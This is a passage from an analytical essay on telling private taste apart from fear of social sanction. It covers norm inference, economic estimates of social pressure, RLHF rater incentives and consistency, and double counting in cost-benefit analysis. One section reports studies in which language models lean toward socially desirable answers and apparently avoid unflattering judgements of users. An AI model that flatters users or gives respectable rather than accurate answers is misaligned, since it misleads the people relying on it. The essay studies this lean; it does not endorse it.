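The larger difficulty is that people fear some neighbours more than others. With four residents, the altruism model has four values of λ to estimate, while a sanction model could need twelve for a single offence, one for each resident's fear of each of the others. Comparing nights with and without a particular neighbour would show how much that neighbour adds to a resident's fear, provided the effects of the sanctions add up. They may not, because being shunned by the whole street could hurt more than the separate slights combined. The theorem doesn't cover fear that depends on who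 is present, because it assumes each agent has one level of altruism that stays the same in every group.

### A cause that many people share

A learner can also compare people instead of settings. If twenty residents with different tastes all keep quiet, something they share may be responsible. Suppose each resident would have an even chance of drumming if there were no norm. The probability that all twenty are quiet by coincidence is then 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million, so a norm is a much better explanation. But the norm would keep residents quiet whatever their tastes, so the learner should still give even odds that any particular resident would like to drum.

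The conclusion depends heavily on what the learner assumes about people's tastes. If 95 percent of people would rather not drum at night, there is a 36 percent chance that twenty residents would all stay quiet even without a sanction.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people reason in this way, treating norms as causes that act on everyone present and desires as causes that belong to individuals. They compared three models of how people might think norms work:

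- In the *fully connected* model, norms affect both what people want and, separately, what they do.
- In the *joint effect* model, norms affect actions but leave desires alone.
- In the *desire mediation* model, norms affect actions only by changing desires.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and gave each of them two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table instead of returning it, and Casey, who has been watching, can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can object. Some participants judged how likely the norms and desires were to begin with and how these would affect each character's actions. Tan and Ong used these answers to set up the models, then compared the models' inferences with the judgments of other participants about what the characters' actions implied about norms and desires.

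As the models predicted, participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing someone else object. They also thought that a norm changes what people want, contrary to the joint effect model. And for a given desire, they expected the norm to change what people do, contrary to the desire mediation model. That should favour the fully connected model, but the correlations with participants' final judgements were mixed:

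| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Of the three main models, the fully connected one fitted best in the litter story but worst in the tray story, where it did no better than a model without norms. Tan and Ong still prefer it because of the direct judgements and because its average fit was slightly higher. They suggest that participants may have had different theories of norms. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norm existed, so they had little to learn from compliance.

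The study examines how people explain behaviour but doesn't test whether their explanations are right. The fully connected model also doesn't isolate fear. Its path from norms to desires resembles internalisation, but its direct path from norms to actions combines the social penalties people expect with any obligation they feel apart from their desires.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an artificial learner that reasoned in a similar way. It watched three experienced agents share an orchard and a river, and considered 68 possible rules. When five rules were in force, the learner had accepted 83 percent of them by the end, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others were about situations that never arose. For example, the learner inferred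 that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because the agents never let it get that dirty.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues describe the same tendency in a method that looks for rewarding actions an expert could have taken but didn't. The method typically ends up forbidding everything the expert didn't do, so they propose observing experts at many different tasks. A resident who avoids noise when hanging pictures, hosting parties and moving furniture gives better evidence of a norm about noise than one who never drums.

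### Estimating social pressure across a population

Economists have tried to estimate such pressures from large surveys. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano, 2026) studies norms that may depend on each other. In Sierra Leone, it examines female genital cutting and child marriage. In its model, families choose neither practice, either one alone, or both. Each practice has an intrinsic value and a social payoff, which rises with the share of the previous birth cohort in the same region and ethnic group that followed the practice.

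If u(A) and u(B) are the values of following each norm alone, then the value of following both is

u(AB) = u(A) + u(B) + Γ + (s(AB) - s(A) - s(B)) × p(AB)

Γ is the extra intrinsic value of combining the norms, and p(AB) is the share of people who follow both. The s terms measure social pressure. s(AB) exceeds s(A) + s(B) if people who follow both norms punish someone who follows neither by more than the two separate penalties combined.

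Families might combine the two practices because each makes the other more valuable, or because an unrecorded attitude favours both. To distinguish these explanations, La Ferrara and colleagues need something that changes the appeal of only one practice. They use legal bans on child marriage, comparing women young enough to be affected with older women.

In Sierra Leone, with data on 33,161 women, the estimated social pressure was 2.46 for cutting and 0.36 for child marriage, measured in standard deviations of the unexplained differences between individuals. Γ was about 1, so the practices reinforce each other, probably because the initiation that includes cutting also marks a girl as ready to marry. Allowing for an extra penalty for rejecting both norms made no detectable difference. In a simulation, weakening the social pressure for cutting by 10 percent reduced the share of women who experienced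 either practice by about 16 percentage points after ten years.

The pattern was different for polygyny and child marriage in Nigeria, where the estimates are based on data from 128,785 women. The separate pressures were 2.45 and 1.26, but the combined pressure was 3.01, clearly less than their sum of 3.71. An observer who studied one norm at a time would miss such interactions and might mistake pressure from one norm for a preference for another.

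These estimates depend on each ban not directly affecting the appeal of the other practice. If families took the ban in Sierra Leone as a sign that the state disapproved of traditional practices in general, the ban would have directly affected the appeal of cutting too. The estimates also rely heavily on the ban's effect on child marriage, which was small, at an estimated 0.07 standard deviations.

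We also can't tell from choices alone whether s is a punishment for breaking a norm or a reward for following it. La Ferrara and colleagues show that their model predicts the same choices in both cases. On the drummer's street, praise for silence (+15) and shunning for drumming (−15) would produce identical logs, but a quiet resident would be 15 units better off with the praise than with the threat of shunning.

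Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, show that the same choices can be consistent with different effects on welfare. Households may be more inclined to buy a mosquito net when their neighbours buy one because they like to fit in, or because they think other people's nets drive mosquitoes towards unprotected homes. Suppose a subsidy leads many more neighbours to buy and, to use invented numbers, this makes buying worth 1 more under the first explanation, or not buying worth 1 less under the second. Either way, the value of buying relative to not buying rises by 1, so households make the same choices, but those without nets are worse off only under the second explanation.

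Bhattacharya and colleagues could use data from a pricing experiment in eleven Kenyan villages to predict how many households would buy mosquito nets under a subsidy. But they couldn't tell whether the subsidy would do good or harm overall, because the same estimated social effect was compatible with both. They suggest asking people what they believe, since choices reveal only the combined social effect.

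### When there is nothing to compare

Under some norms, whether people think they are observed never varies. A resident who believes that a god hears every drum expects to be heard on every street and every night. If everyone holds this belief, comparing people won't help either, and the effect of the sanction will look like a universal dislike of drumming. An observer might still learn something by asking people what they think would happen if they drummed, or by watching someone who has just lost their faith.

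When a resident has fully internalised the norm, changing the audience shows that fear isn't what keeps them quiet, but it doesn't separate v from m. The sum v + m can be the same for a principled resident who would love to drum and for one who finds drumming a chore.

In the traffic-light experiments, participants lost money for every second they took, so Gächter and colleagues knew how much money participants gave up by obeying the rule. An observer on the street can't measure how much someone would enjoy drumming in the same way. If the resident objects only to noise, seeing whether the person plays electronic drums through headphones might reveal that enjoyment.

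A more radical view is that people may have no taste separate from social influence. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes preferences as something people construct from memories, social context and identity, rather than as causes that exist before social life. Its example is someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later, which a model with fixed preferences can't explain. A modeller could reply that rewards may depend on a person's circumstances and history. The objection is stronger against the idea that removing every social influence would reveal the resident's real preference. It still makes sense to ask what the resident would do with headphones or on an empty street, but the answers may differ without any of them being the true one.

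Where no comparison is available, a learner can still set limits on how much a resident would value drumming without the sanction, v + m. If the neighbours might punish drumming but would never reward it, the expected sanction can't be negative, so a total of -5 means that v + m is at least -5. If the learner also has reason to think that no resident expects a sanction above 20, v + m lies between -5 and 15. The learner still can't tell whether the resident would hate to drum or love to.

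## What human ratings record when AI models are trained on them

People who rate a chatbot's answers for a living also face sanctions, but from an employer rather than neighbours. Suppose the drummer takes such a job. A user asks the chatbot whether it is all right to practise the drums at ten in the evening. Answer A says to go ahead, and answer B recommends waiting until morning for the neighbours' sake. The drummer has to click on the better answer, and a reward model will learn from the click.

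### The rater's job

Companies differ in how much freedom they give raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares several published accounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, OpenAI gave raters written instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When choosing raters, it used 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

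Raters can also lose their jobs or have to defend their answers to colleagues. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's models. Pay started at $16 an hour, and one rater's time limit shrank from 30 minutes per task to 15. Several workers said layoffs since the start of 2025 had reduced the number of raters to roughly 1,500. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into giving way. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models.

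Employers usually catch careless work by slipping in items they have already labelled themselves. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) describes a dataset of tweets that crowd workers labelled as offensive or not. The researchers blocked workers whose labels didn't match the prepared "gold standard" answers, and discarded the work of anyone below 70 percent accuracy, although they still paid for it. But people legitimately disagree about what is offensive, so a careful worker with unusual views can look careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference ratings typically have no true label, and that the finished model's performance is too delayed and noisy to show how hard any one rater worked.

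### Which parts of U a click contains

All the parts of U can affect the drummer's click. Private taste, v, is how much the drummer likes answer A. Neither choice leads to any drumming, so the pleasure of playing has little influence, just as it had little influence on the statements at the residents' meeting. Conscience, m, includes the drummer's views about noise and any sense of duty to do the job honestly. The expected sanction, qs, now comes from the employer.

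Suppose taste and conscience together favour A by 1 unit. One item in twenty is a hidden test, the drummer is sure that the company's answer is B, and failing a test is as bad as losing 40 units. Clicking on A then carries an expected sanction of 0.05 × 40 = 2, so A's net advantage over B is 1 - 2 = -1. With β = 1, the chance of clicking on A falls from 73 to 27 percent, and the reward model is trained as if the drummer thought B was better.

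Whether that is a mistake depends on why the company wanted the rating. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might have. If they are there to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the hidden test works as intended, because the designers wanted B. If they are there as evidence of what the community thinks, the test destroys that evidence. If they have some authority over the model as a representative sample of the public, punishing them for disagreeing with the designers takes that authority away. A rating that correctly records company policy can therefore be misattributed if someone reads it as public opinion.

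The numbers in this example are invented, and there is little evidence about how strongly real raters respond to such incentives. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people corrected labels suggested by a machine. They corrected slightly more labels when their pay depended on performance, but the effect was too small to matter. They also showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. The task gave them little reason to hide an opinion, so it is weak evidence about how people rate harm or offence.

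In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 20.4 percent of surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said they had answered questions about offensive content untruthfully. They may have feared having their work rejected or wanted to get an unpleasant task over with. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) found that the political leanings and sexist attitudes of 109 workers affected how well their labels for misogynistic tweets matched those of experts. Interviews with nine workers suggested that employment conditions can also bias the labels.

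### Judging by a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters usually don't report what they want for themselves. A typical question asks how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmful. They call the response a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement because the rater judges how good something is as an answer of that kind, not how good it would be for the rater or overall. The drummer can sincerely judge that B is the more considerate answer while hoping that the user plays anyway. On this view, ratings are evidence about a standard such as harmlessness, and training on them aligns a model with that standard rather than with anyone's preferences. This is part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case for aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles.

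If they are right, some of the worry about misattribution disappears. A rater who enjoys a crude joke but marks it as offensive isn't falsifying a preference, because nobody asked whether the rater enjoyed it. The mistake would come later, if someone took the reward model's low score to mean that people dislike crude jokes.

Social pressure can still affect a judgement about a standard. A rater who would privately apply the standard leniently may give the stricter verdict a reviewer seems to expect. Other raters may be sincere but wrong about the norm. To answer "Would most people find this offensive?", a rater has to report what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, and such expectations can be mistaken, as when most of the married men in Riyadh misjudged what other men thought about women working. A reward model could learn a similar mistake from its raters even if none of them felt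 any social pressure.

The argument also affects how to combine ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, a simple average is a reasonable way to estimate how much people would enjoy the model, but a poor way to decide whether a company should offer it, since copyright holders may have a justified objection. When raters judge harmfulness, most may fail to recognise an antisemitic trope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to prioritise the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

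How well this account fits depends on what raters are asked. Some raters are simply asked which answer they prefer. Other tasks are ambiguous, according to Coyne, who cites InstructGPT's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of what these words mean. If raters choose differently, the dataset mixes answers to several questions without recording which question each rater answered. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often disagree.

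### Ratings without a stable preference

A rater may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check for this before working out how to combine ratings. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political question again months later. *Position* sorts ratings into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. Each row gives one person's scores for the same exchange on different occasions.

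| Kind of response | What the rater does | Example | Cases out of 44 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
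| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may be unsettled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. Developers can ask for the same rating again later, reword the item without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. A rating that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference.

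Existing datasets allow only some of these tests. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and in 136 pairs (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, so in the others the rater may have liked one answer better. In 44 of the 65, both answers also came from the same model. The table shows these 44 cases, which the researchers classified by reading them. Because all 44 had already failed a consistency test, the table can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

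The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second request for an ordinary engineering question, so the difference in scores may reflect ignorance rather than the lack of a view.

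The researcher who assessed four other pairs judged one prompt in each to be clearly worse. About 8 percent of the comparisons strongly contradicted that judgment. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic account of children abusing one over several days.

Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is not the full explanation. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographics, politics or personality, so it is hard to solve the problem by hiring different people.

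Ghafouri and colleagues gave PluriHarms raters an inconsistency score for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, to find out whether inconsistency affects the results. The score is the variance of a rater's ratings within the theme, divided by the variance expected if the same number of prompts had been drawn at random from everything that person rated. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

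The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, although their summary describes the figure as the shift that filtering produces. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation with panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. The verdicts of such small panels evidently depend on who is on them, but the simulation doesn't show which panels were right.

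The inconsistency score is also flawed because it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose one prompt about self-harm asks for a helpline and another asks for methods. A rater who gives them 5 and 95 has made a sensible distinction but gets a worse consistency score than a rater who gives both 90. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from raters who treat everything on a sensitive theme as harmful, perhaps because that is safer for them at work.

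Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering ratings in this way would produce a better reward model, but their simplest test, repeating some of the ratings, is cheap. In a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Pressure that never changes

Consistency tests look for ratings that change when they shouldn't. A rater who always expects the same sanction gives the same answer every time, and so passes. Suppose three people score answer A, which tells the user to go ahead and drum, on Monday and again on Friday with the question reworded:

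| Rater | Private score | Monday | Friday | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks A is a poor answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | Passes |
| Thinks A is good, always expects a check | 70 | 30 | 30 | Passes |
| Thinks A is good, expects a check only on Monday | 70 | 30 | 70 | Fails |

The test can't distinguish the first two raters, although only one is afraid. It rejects the third, whose Friday score is the only sign in the data that anyone likes the answer. Swapping the order of the answers wouldn't help. Asking about related topics wouldn't help either if the rater expects to be checked on those too.

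Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of consistency tests. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all while measuring something different from a rater who takes it to mean "supportive". Their paper also lists a rating's ability to predict actual choices as a sign of a genuine preference. Comparing ratings with choices could expose the frightened rater, who may well choose answers like A when using a chatbot at home. Without that comparison, developers would have to change who can see the rating, as list experiments do by making individual answers untraceable.

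Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a pressure that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a related problem, in which stress or distressing material changes what raters reward. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in an altered state, and that state changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the average probability becomes

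p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without the shift. The same formula applies to fear of a sanction. Suppose raters would otherwise choose A half the time, but a fifth of the ratings come from people who expect trouble for choosing it, which makes them 15 percentage points less likely to do so. Then p = 0.5 - 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.47, and it stays there however many ratings the company collects. If the mistakes were random, they would cancel out.

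A reward model that fits this probability exactly gives A a score of log(0.47/0.53), or about -0.12, relative to B. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small difference. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a shift of Δr in the reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Real training only approximates this, and the result also depends on how the reward model scores many other answers.

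Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which reduces the information in a dataset. If raters work in teams of 200 and the correlation between teammates' ratings is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present rater-state bias as a hypothesis and have no data from raters. They predict that raters under prolonged strain will increasingly favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and less is known about raters who compare chatbot answers. A test for this bias could look for ratings that drift over a work session or jump when conditions change, but a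 fear of being checked that stayed constant throughout the job would produce neither pattern.

### Models that give respectable answers

If raters reward answers that seem acceptable rather than answers that match what they think, a model trained on their ratings might learn to favour acceptable answers too. Some models lean towards socially desirable answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models simulate 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. The models were given each person's race, age, politics and similar traits, and answered ten survey questions as that person would. Nine of the questions had an identifiable socially desirable answer, such as increasing government help with health insurance.

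All three models leaned towards the desirable answers more than the respondents did. On a scale from 0 (no net lean) to 1 (the largest possible lean), the averages were 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the models may partly have been favouring a political position. The models were also compared with people's survey answers, which may be more respectable than what those people think.

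Chapala and colleagues then tried techniques that survey researchers use with people. On its own, asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reliably reduced the lean in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. A preamble that asked for honesty and promised not to judge the answers had no reliable effect on the lean in the Llama models, and it moved GPT-4.1-mini's answers further from those of the real respondents. Reassurance might have helped if the models were imitating respondents who fear being judged. But the preamble also asked for "genuine thoughts", which may have drawn out the model's default opinions rather than those of the simulated person.

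Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report another result in *PACIFIC* that might reflect social desirability. They asked a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, to infer personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness from synthetic statements of what a user likes. The model identified people who were high on a trait but recognised those who were low only 0 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the trait. Its overall accuracy was 54.5 percent, compared with 86 percent when it inferred traits from the answer options to multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that human feedback taught the model to avoid unflattering judgements of users.

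Zhao and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and a model that answered "high" every time would get much the same score, since it would be right half the time. Neuroticism also fits the explanation poorly. A flattering model would probably call people emotionally stable, yet this one recognised high neuroticism better than low. But the study coded high neuroticism as a liking for safety and guarantees, which a cautious model might treat as a good trait.

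Both studies measured what models do and had no data on what raters wanted or feared. Chapala and colleagues tested only models that had already been through instruction training, so the lean could have come from the text the models first learned from. Comparing each model with its version from before instruction training would test this, but wouldn't show why the raters chose as they did. Developers discourage stereotypes, and a rater who sincerely agrees with that policy produces the same data as one who only fears breaking it. A model can acquire the lean without human raters, because in Constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, a model compares answers using principles that people have written.

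### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people who rate AI outputs are observed, anonymous or accountable for their answers, which would directly test how much fear of sanction affects their ratings. Some studies have varied other parts of the task. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) found that asking raters about their lived experience before they labelled possibly hateful posts shifted their judgements of harm and widened the range of labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that interface design and other interventions can change which mathematical model of preference people's ratings fit. These experiments show that the way developers collect ratings affects them, but they don't show how much of the effect is due to fear of sanction.

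The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give all raters the same guidelines, the same pairs of answers and a fixed wage, then randomly assign them to three groups. In the first group, the company would be unable to trace ratings to raters. In the second, it could trace them but would never check them. In the third, it would ask raters to justify their choices to a reviewer. Each group would need to supply about 4,400 independent ratings to give the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, like the one in the example above. More ratings would be needed if each rater supplied many.

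Anonymous raters might also take less care, since nobody could trace their mistakes. The researchers could check for this by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. If the groups did equally well on those pairs but differed on questions such as whether to drum at ten in the evening, fear of the reviewer would be a much more likely explanation than carelessness.

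## When the same objection is counted twice

A planner deciding whether to allow drumming needs to add up the residents' preferences, but one resident's preferences may already include a response to another's. Economists have studied this problem mostly with kindness rather than fear. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, imagines Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month they could rent a larger flat, with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and, out of affection, $50 for the other to have theirs. These amounts total $300, which is more than the extra rent, but the amounts for their own rooms total only $200.

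Suppose they trust the larger total, take the flat and split the rent. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25, and Bob loses the same on his lounge. They also care about each other, and each values the other's gains and losses at half their own, so the other's loss leaves each of them another $12.50 worse off, for a total of $37.50.

The $300 includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret that he has to pay for it. At half weight, his $125 share of the rent counts as a $62.50 loss to her, and her share counts as the same loss to him. The total is then 300 - 250 - 125 = -75, or -$37.50 each. Applying sympathy to both benefits and costs multiplies the private result, 200 - 250 = -50, by 1.5, which makes the loss larger but can't turn it into a gain.

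### When private values are enough

Bergstrom's general result is about *pure altruism*, which means caring about other people's well-being as they themselves judge it. A pure altruist's overall utility rises with their own private utility and never falls when someone else's private utility rises. If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, the cost can be divided so that everyone is privately better off. If they are all pure altruists, everyone is then better off overall too. Economists call such a project *potentially Pareto improving*, "potentially" because a bad division of the cost could still leave some people worse off.

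A project can fail this test and still please everyone, because a generous person may accept a private loss for someone else's gain. For example, if Bob is rich and would like Alice to have some of his money, even a slightly wasteful project could please them both just because it transfers money to her. Bergstrom therefore also considers situations where no transfer of money alone would please everyone. In those situations, under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, if people's private values for a little more of a shared good add up to less than its cost, no increase in that good can make everyone better off.

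The result depends on the kind of concern people have for each other. Suppose Bob wants Alice to have a study because he thinks she ought to write a novel, and he doesn't care how the rent affects her budget. If she feels the same way about his lounge, each gains 100 + 50 - 125 = $25 from the flat, and $300 is the right total. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, call this kind of concern paternalistic, because it focuses on one aspect of someone's life regardless of what that person prefers. Bergstrom also cites work by the economist Michael Jones-Lee on people who care specifically about others' safety. For them, the right measure lies between the private total and the full total.

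### Whether the motive matters

Governments value things such as public health and wildlife by surveying what people would pay for them, so how they treat altruism can change which projects go ahead. In one survey that Bergstrom describes, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson, 1992) reports the argument that the altruistic part should be left out because including it would count a project's benefits twice.

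According to Bergstrom, the economist Paul Milgrom held that the right measure is the sum of private valuations. Michael Hanemann disagreed because he considered altruism as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. Carson and Hanemann take a similar position in their handbook chapter *Contingent Valuation*, where they write that anything a person cares about is part of that person's utility, whatever the reason. They also doubt that people can reliably divide a total value among their motives, since the answers may depend on which motives the interviewer mentions and in what order.

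Hanemann has a good point about legitimacy, since Alice's affection for Bob is no reason to exclude her $50. But if she is a pure altruist, the same affection makes her mind the rent he pays, and a survey question about only what the flat is worth to her doesn't capture that. Bergstrom's remedy is to ask Alice for the most she would pay if she and Bob split the cost equally. She answers $100, compared with $150 when asked what she would pay for the larger flat.

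Johansson and Kriström trace the problem to what people assume about other people's payments. In their numerical example, a pure altruist values an environmental improvement at 198 for her own benefit, and the other person values it at 394. If a survey asks whether she would accept a charge that both of them must pay, she agrees to anything up to about 264, because the other person would pay less than the improvement is worth to them. When the improvement is worth less to the other person than to her, her limit falls to about 159, so altruism can also make people understate their own benefit. The distortion disappears if she believes that everyone will pay exactly what the improvement is worth to them.

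*Citizen Preferences and BCA* offers a way to keep altruism in benefit-cost analysis. It extends Bergstrom's model to cover what people would pay if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy, and it gives each person's preference equal weight.

### From sympathy to shunning

Suppose three neighbours would each lose 2 from the drumming. A kind drummer, whom nobody threatens, would gain 8 from it but also counts the neighbours' losses at half weight, for a total of 8 - 3 = 5. If a planner adds the neighbours' -6 to that 5, the sum is -1 and the planner chooses silence. Yet the drummer could pay each neighbour 2.25 and everyone would be better off. Adding only the private values gives 8 - 6 = 2, which correctly favours drumming.

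The frightened drummer's total is still -5, which is a taste of 10 minus an expected sanction of 15. Without the shunning, drumming is better than silence by 4, because the drummer gains 10 and the neighbours lose 6 in total. The drummer could pay each of the three neighbours 3 and still be 1 ahead. If a learner treats the -5 as private taste and adds the neighbours' -6, it calculates that silence is better by 11.

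This total counts the neighbours' dislike of noise twice, once as their own loss of 6 and again as the loss of 15 that a resident suffers when they shun him for drumming. The second loss is much larger because the harm a sanction does to its target need not match the harm that provoked it. An objection worth 6 therefore counts for 21, and with these numbers the learner will wrongly favour silence for any resident whose enjoyment of drumming is between 6 and 21.

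If the planner leaves out the neighbours' losses because the drummer's score already reflects their objection, the total is still wrong, at -5 instead of +4. Leaving them out works only if being shunned lowers the drummer's score by exactly 6, the amount the neighbours lose, just as an economist would set a tax on noise equal to the harm it does. Otherwise the planner has to remove the sanction from the drummer's score and keep the neighbours' losses, which requires evidence that separates taste from sanction.

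### If the shunning would really happen

A defender of the learner can reply that -11 is correct. If the resident drums tonight, the neighbours really will shun them. The resident will gain 10 from the drumming and lose 15 from the shunning, and the neighbours will lose 6 from being kept awake. No loss is counted twice, because the 15 falls on the resident and the 6 on the neighbours. An adviser who dismissed the 15 as a distortion could do the resident a lot of harm.

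This reply is right for tonight's decision. The total could be worse than -11, because shunning someone may be unpleasant for the people who do it, just as participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments had to pay to punish. If each neighbour loses 1 by shunning, the total is -14.

But a mediator might consider persuading the neighbours to put up with the drumming. Their agreement would end the shunning, so the total should no longer include the harm from being shunned. The table scores each outcome relative to a silent night, which is set at 0.

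| What the planner is evaluating | Drummer | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumming tonight, with shunning to follow | 10 - 15 = -5 | -6 | -11 |
| Drumming after the neighbours agree to tolerate it | 10 | -6 | +4 |
| The same agreement, using the drummer's learned score | -5 | -6 | -11 |

In the last row, a punishment that nobody would carry out is counted against the drummer. So whether the learner has made an error depends on whether the decision leaves enforcement unchanged.

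Even when enforcement stays the same, the drummer may have misjudged it. If the neighbours are only a third as likely to shun the drummer as the drummer believes, the average loss from shunning is 5 and the true total is 10 - 5 - 6 = -1. The learner's total of -11 would then exaggerate the case for silence, although it would still favour the right option.

### The conditions for double counting

Sanctions lead to double counting when all of these conditions hold:

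- The total includes both the person under threat and the people whose interests lie behind the threat.
- The threatened person's score still contains the expected sanction.
- The planner uses the total to judge a change that would remove or weaken the sanction, without adjusting the score.

The same objection can be counted twice when someone combines the drummer's score with the neighbours' scores. A system that learns from and acts for only the drummer may mistake the drummer's fear for taste, but it can't count the neighbours' objection again because it doesn't add in their scores.

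The people who enforce a norm may also have no interest of their own in it. If the neighbours sleep soundly through the drumming and shun drummers only to look respectable, their own entry is 0. The learner's total is then 10 - 15 + 0 = -5, whereas a truce would be worth +10. This serious mistake is misattribution rather than double counting, because the neighbours have no loss for the planner to count twice.

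Guilt also needs separate treatment. If guilt worth 15 keeps the resident quiet, the total stays at -11 after a truce, because the resident would still feel that loss.

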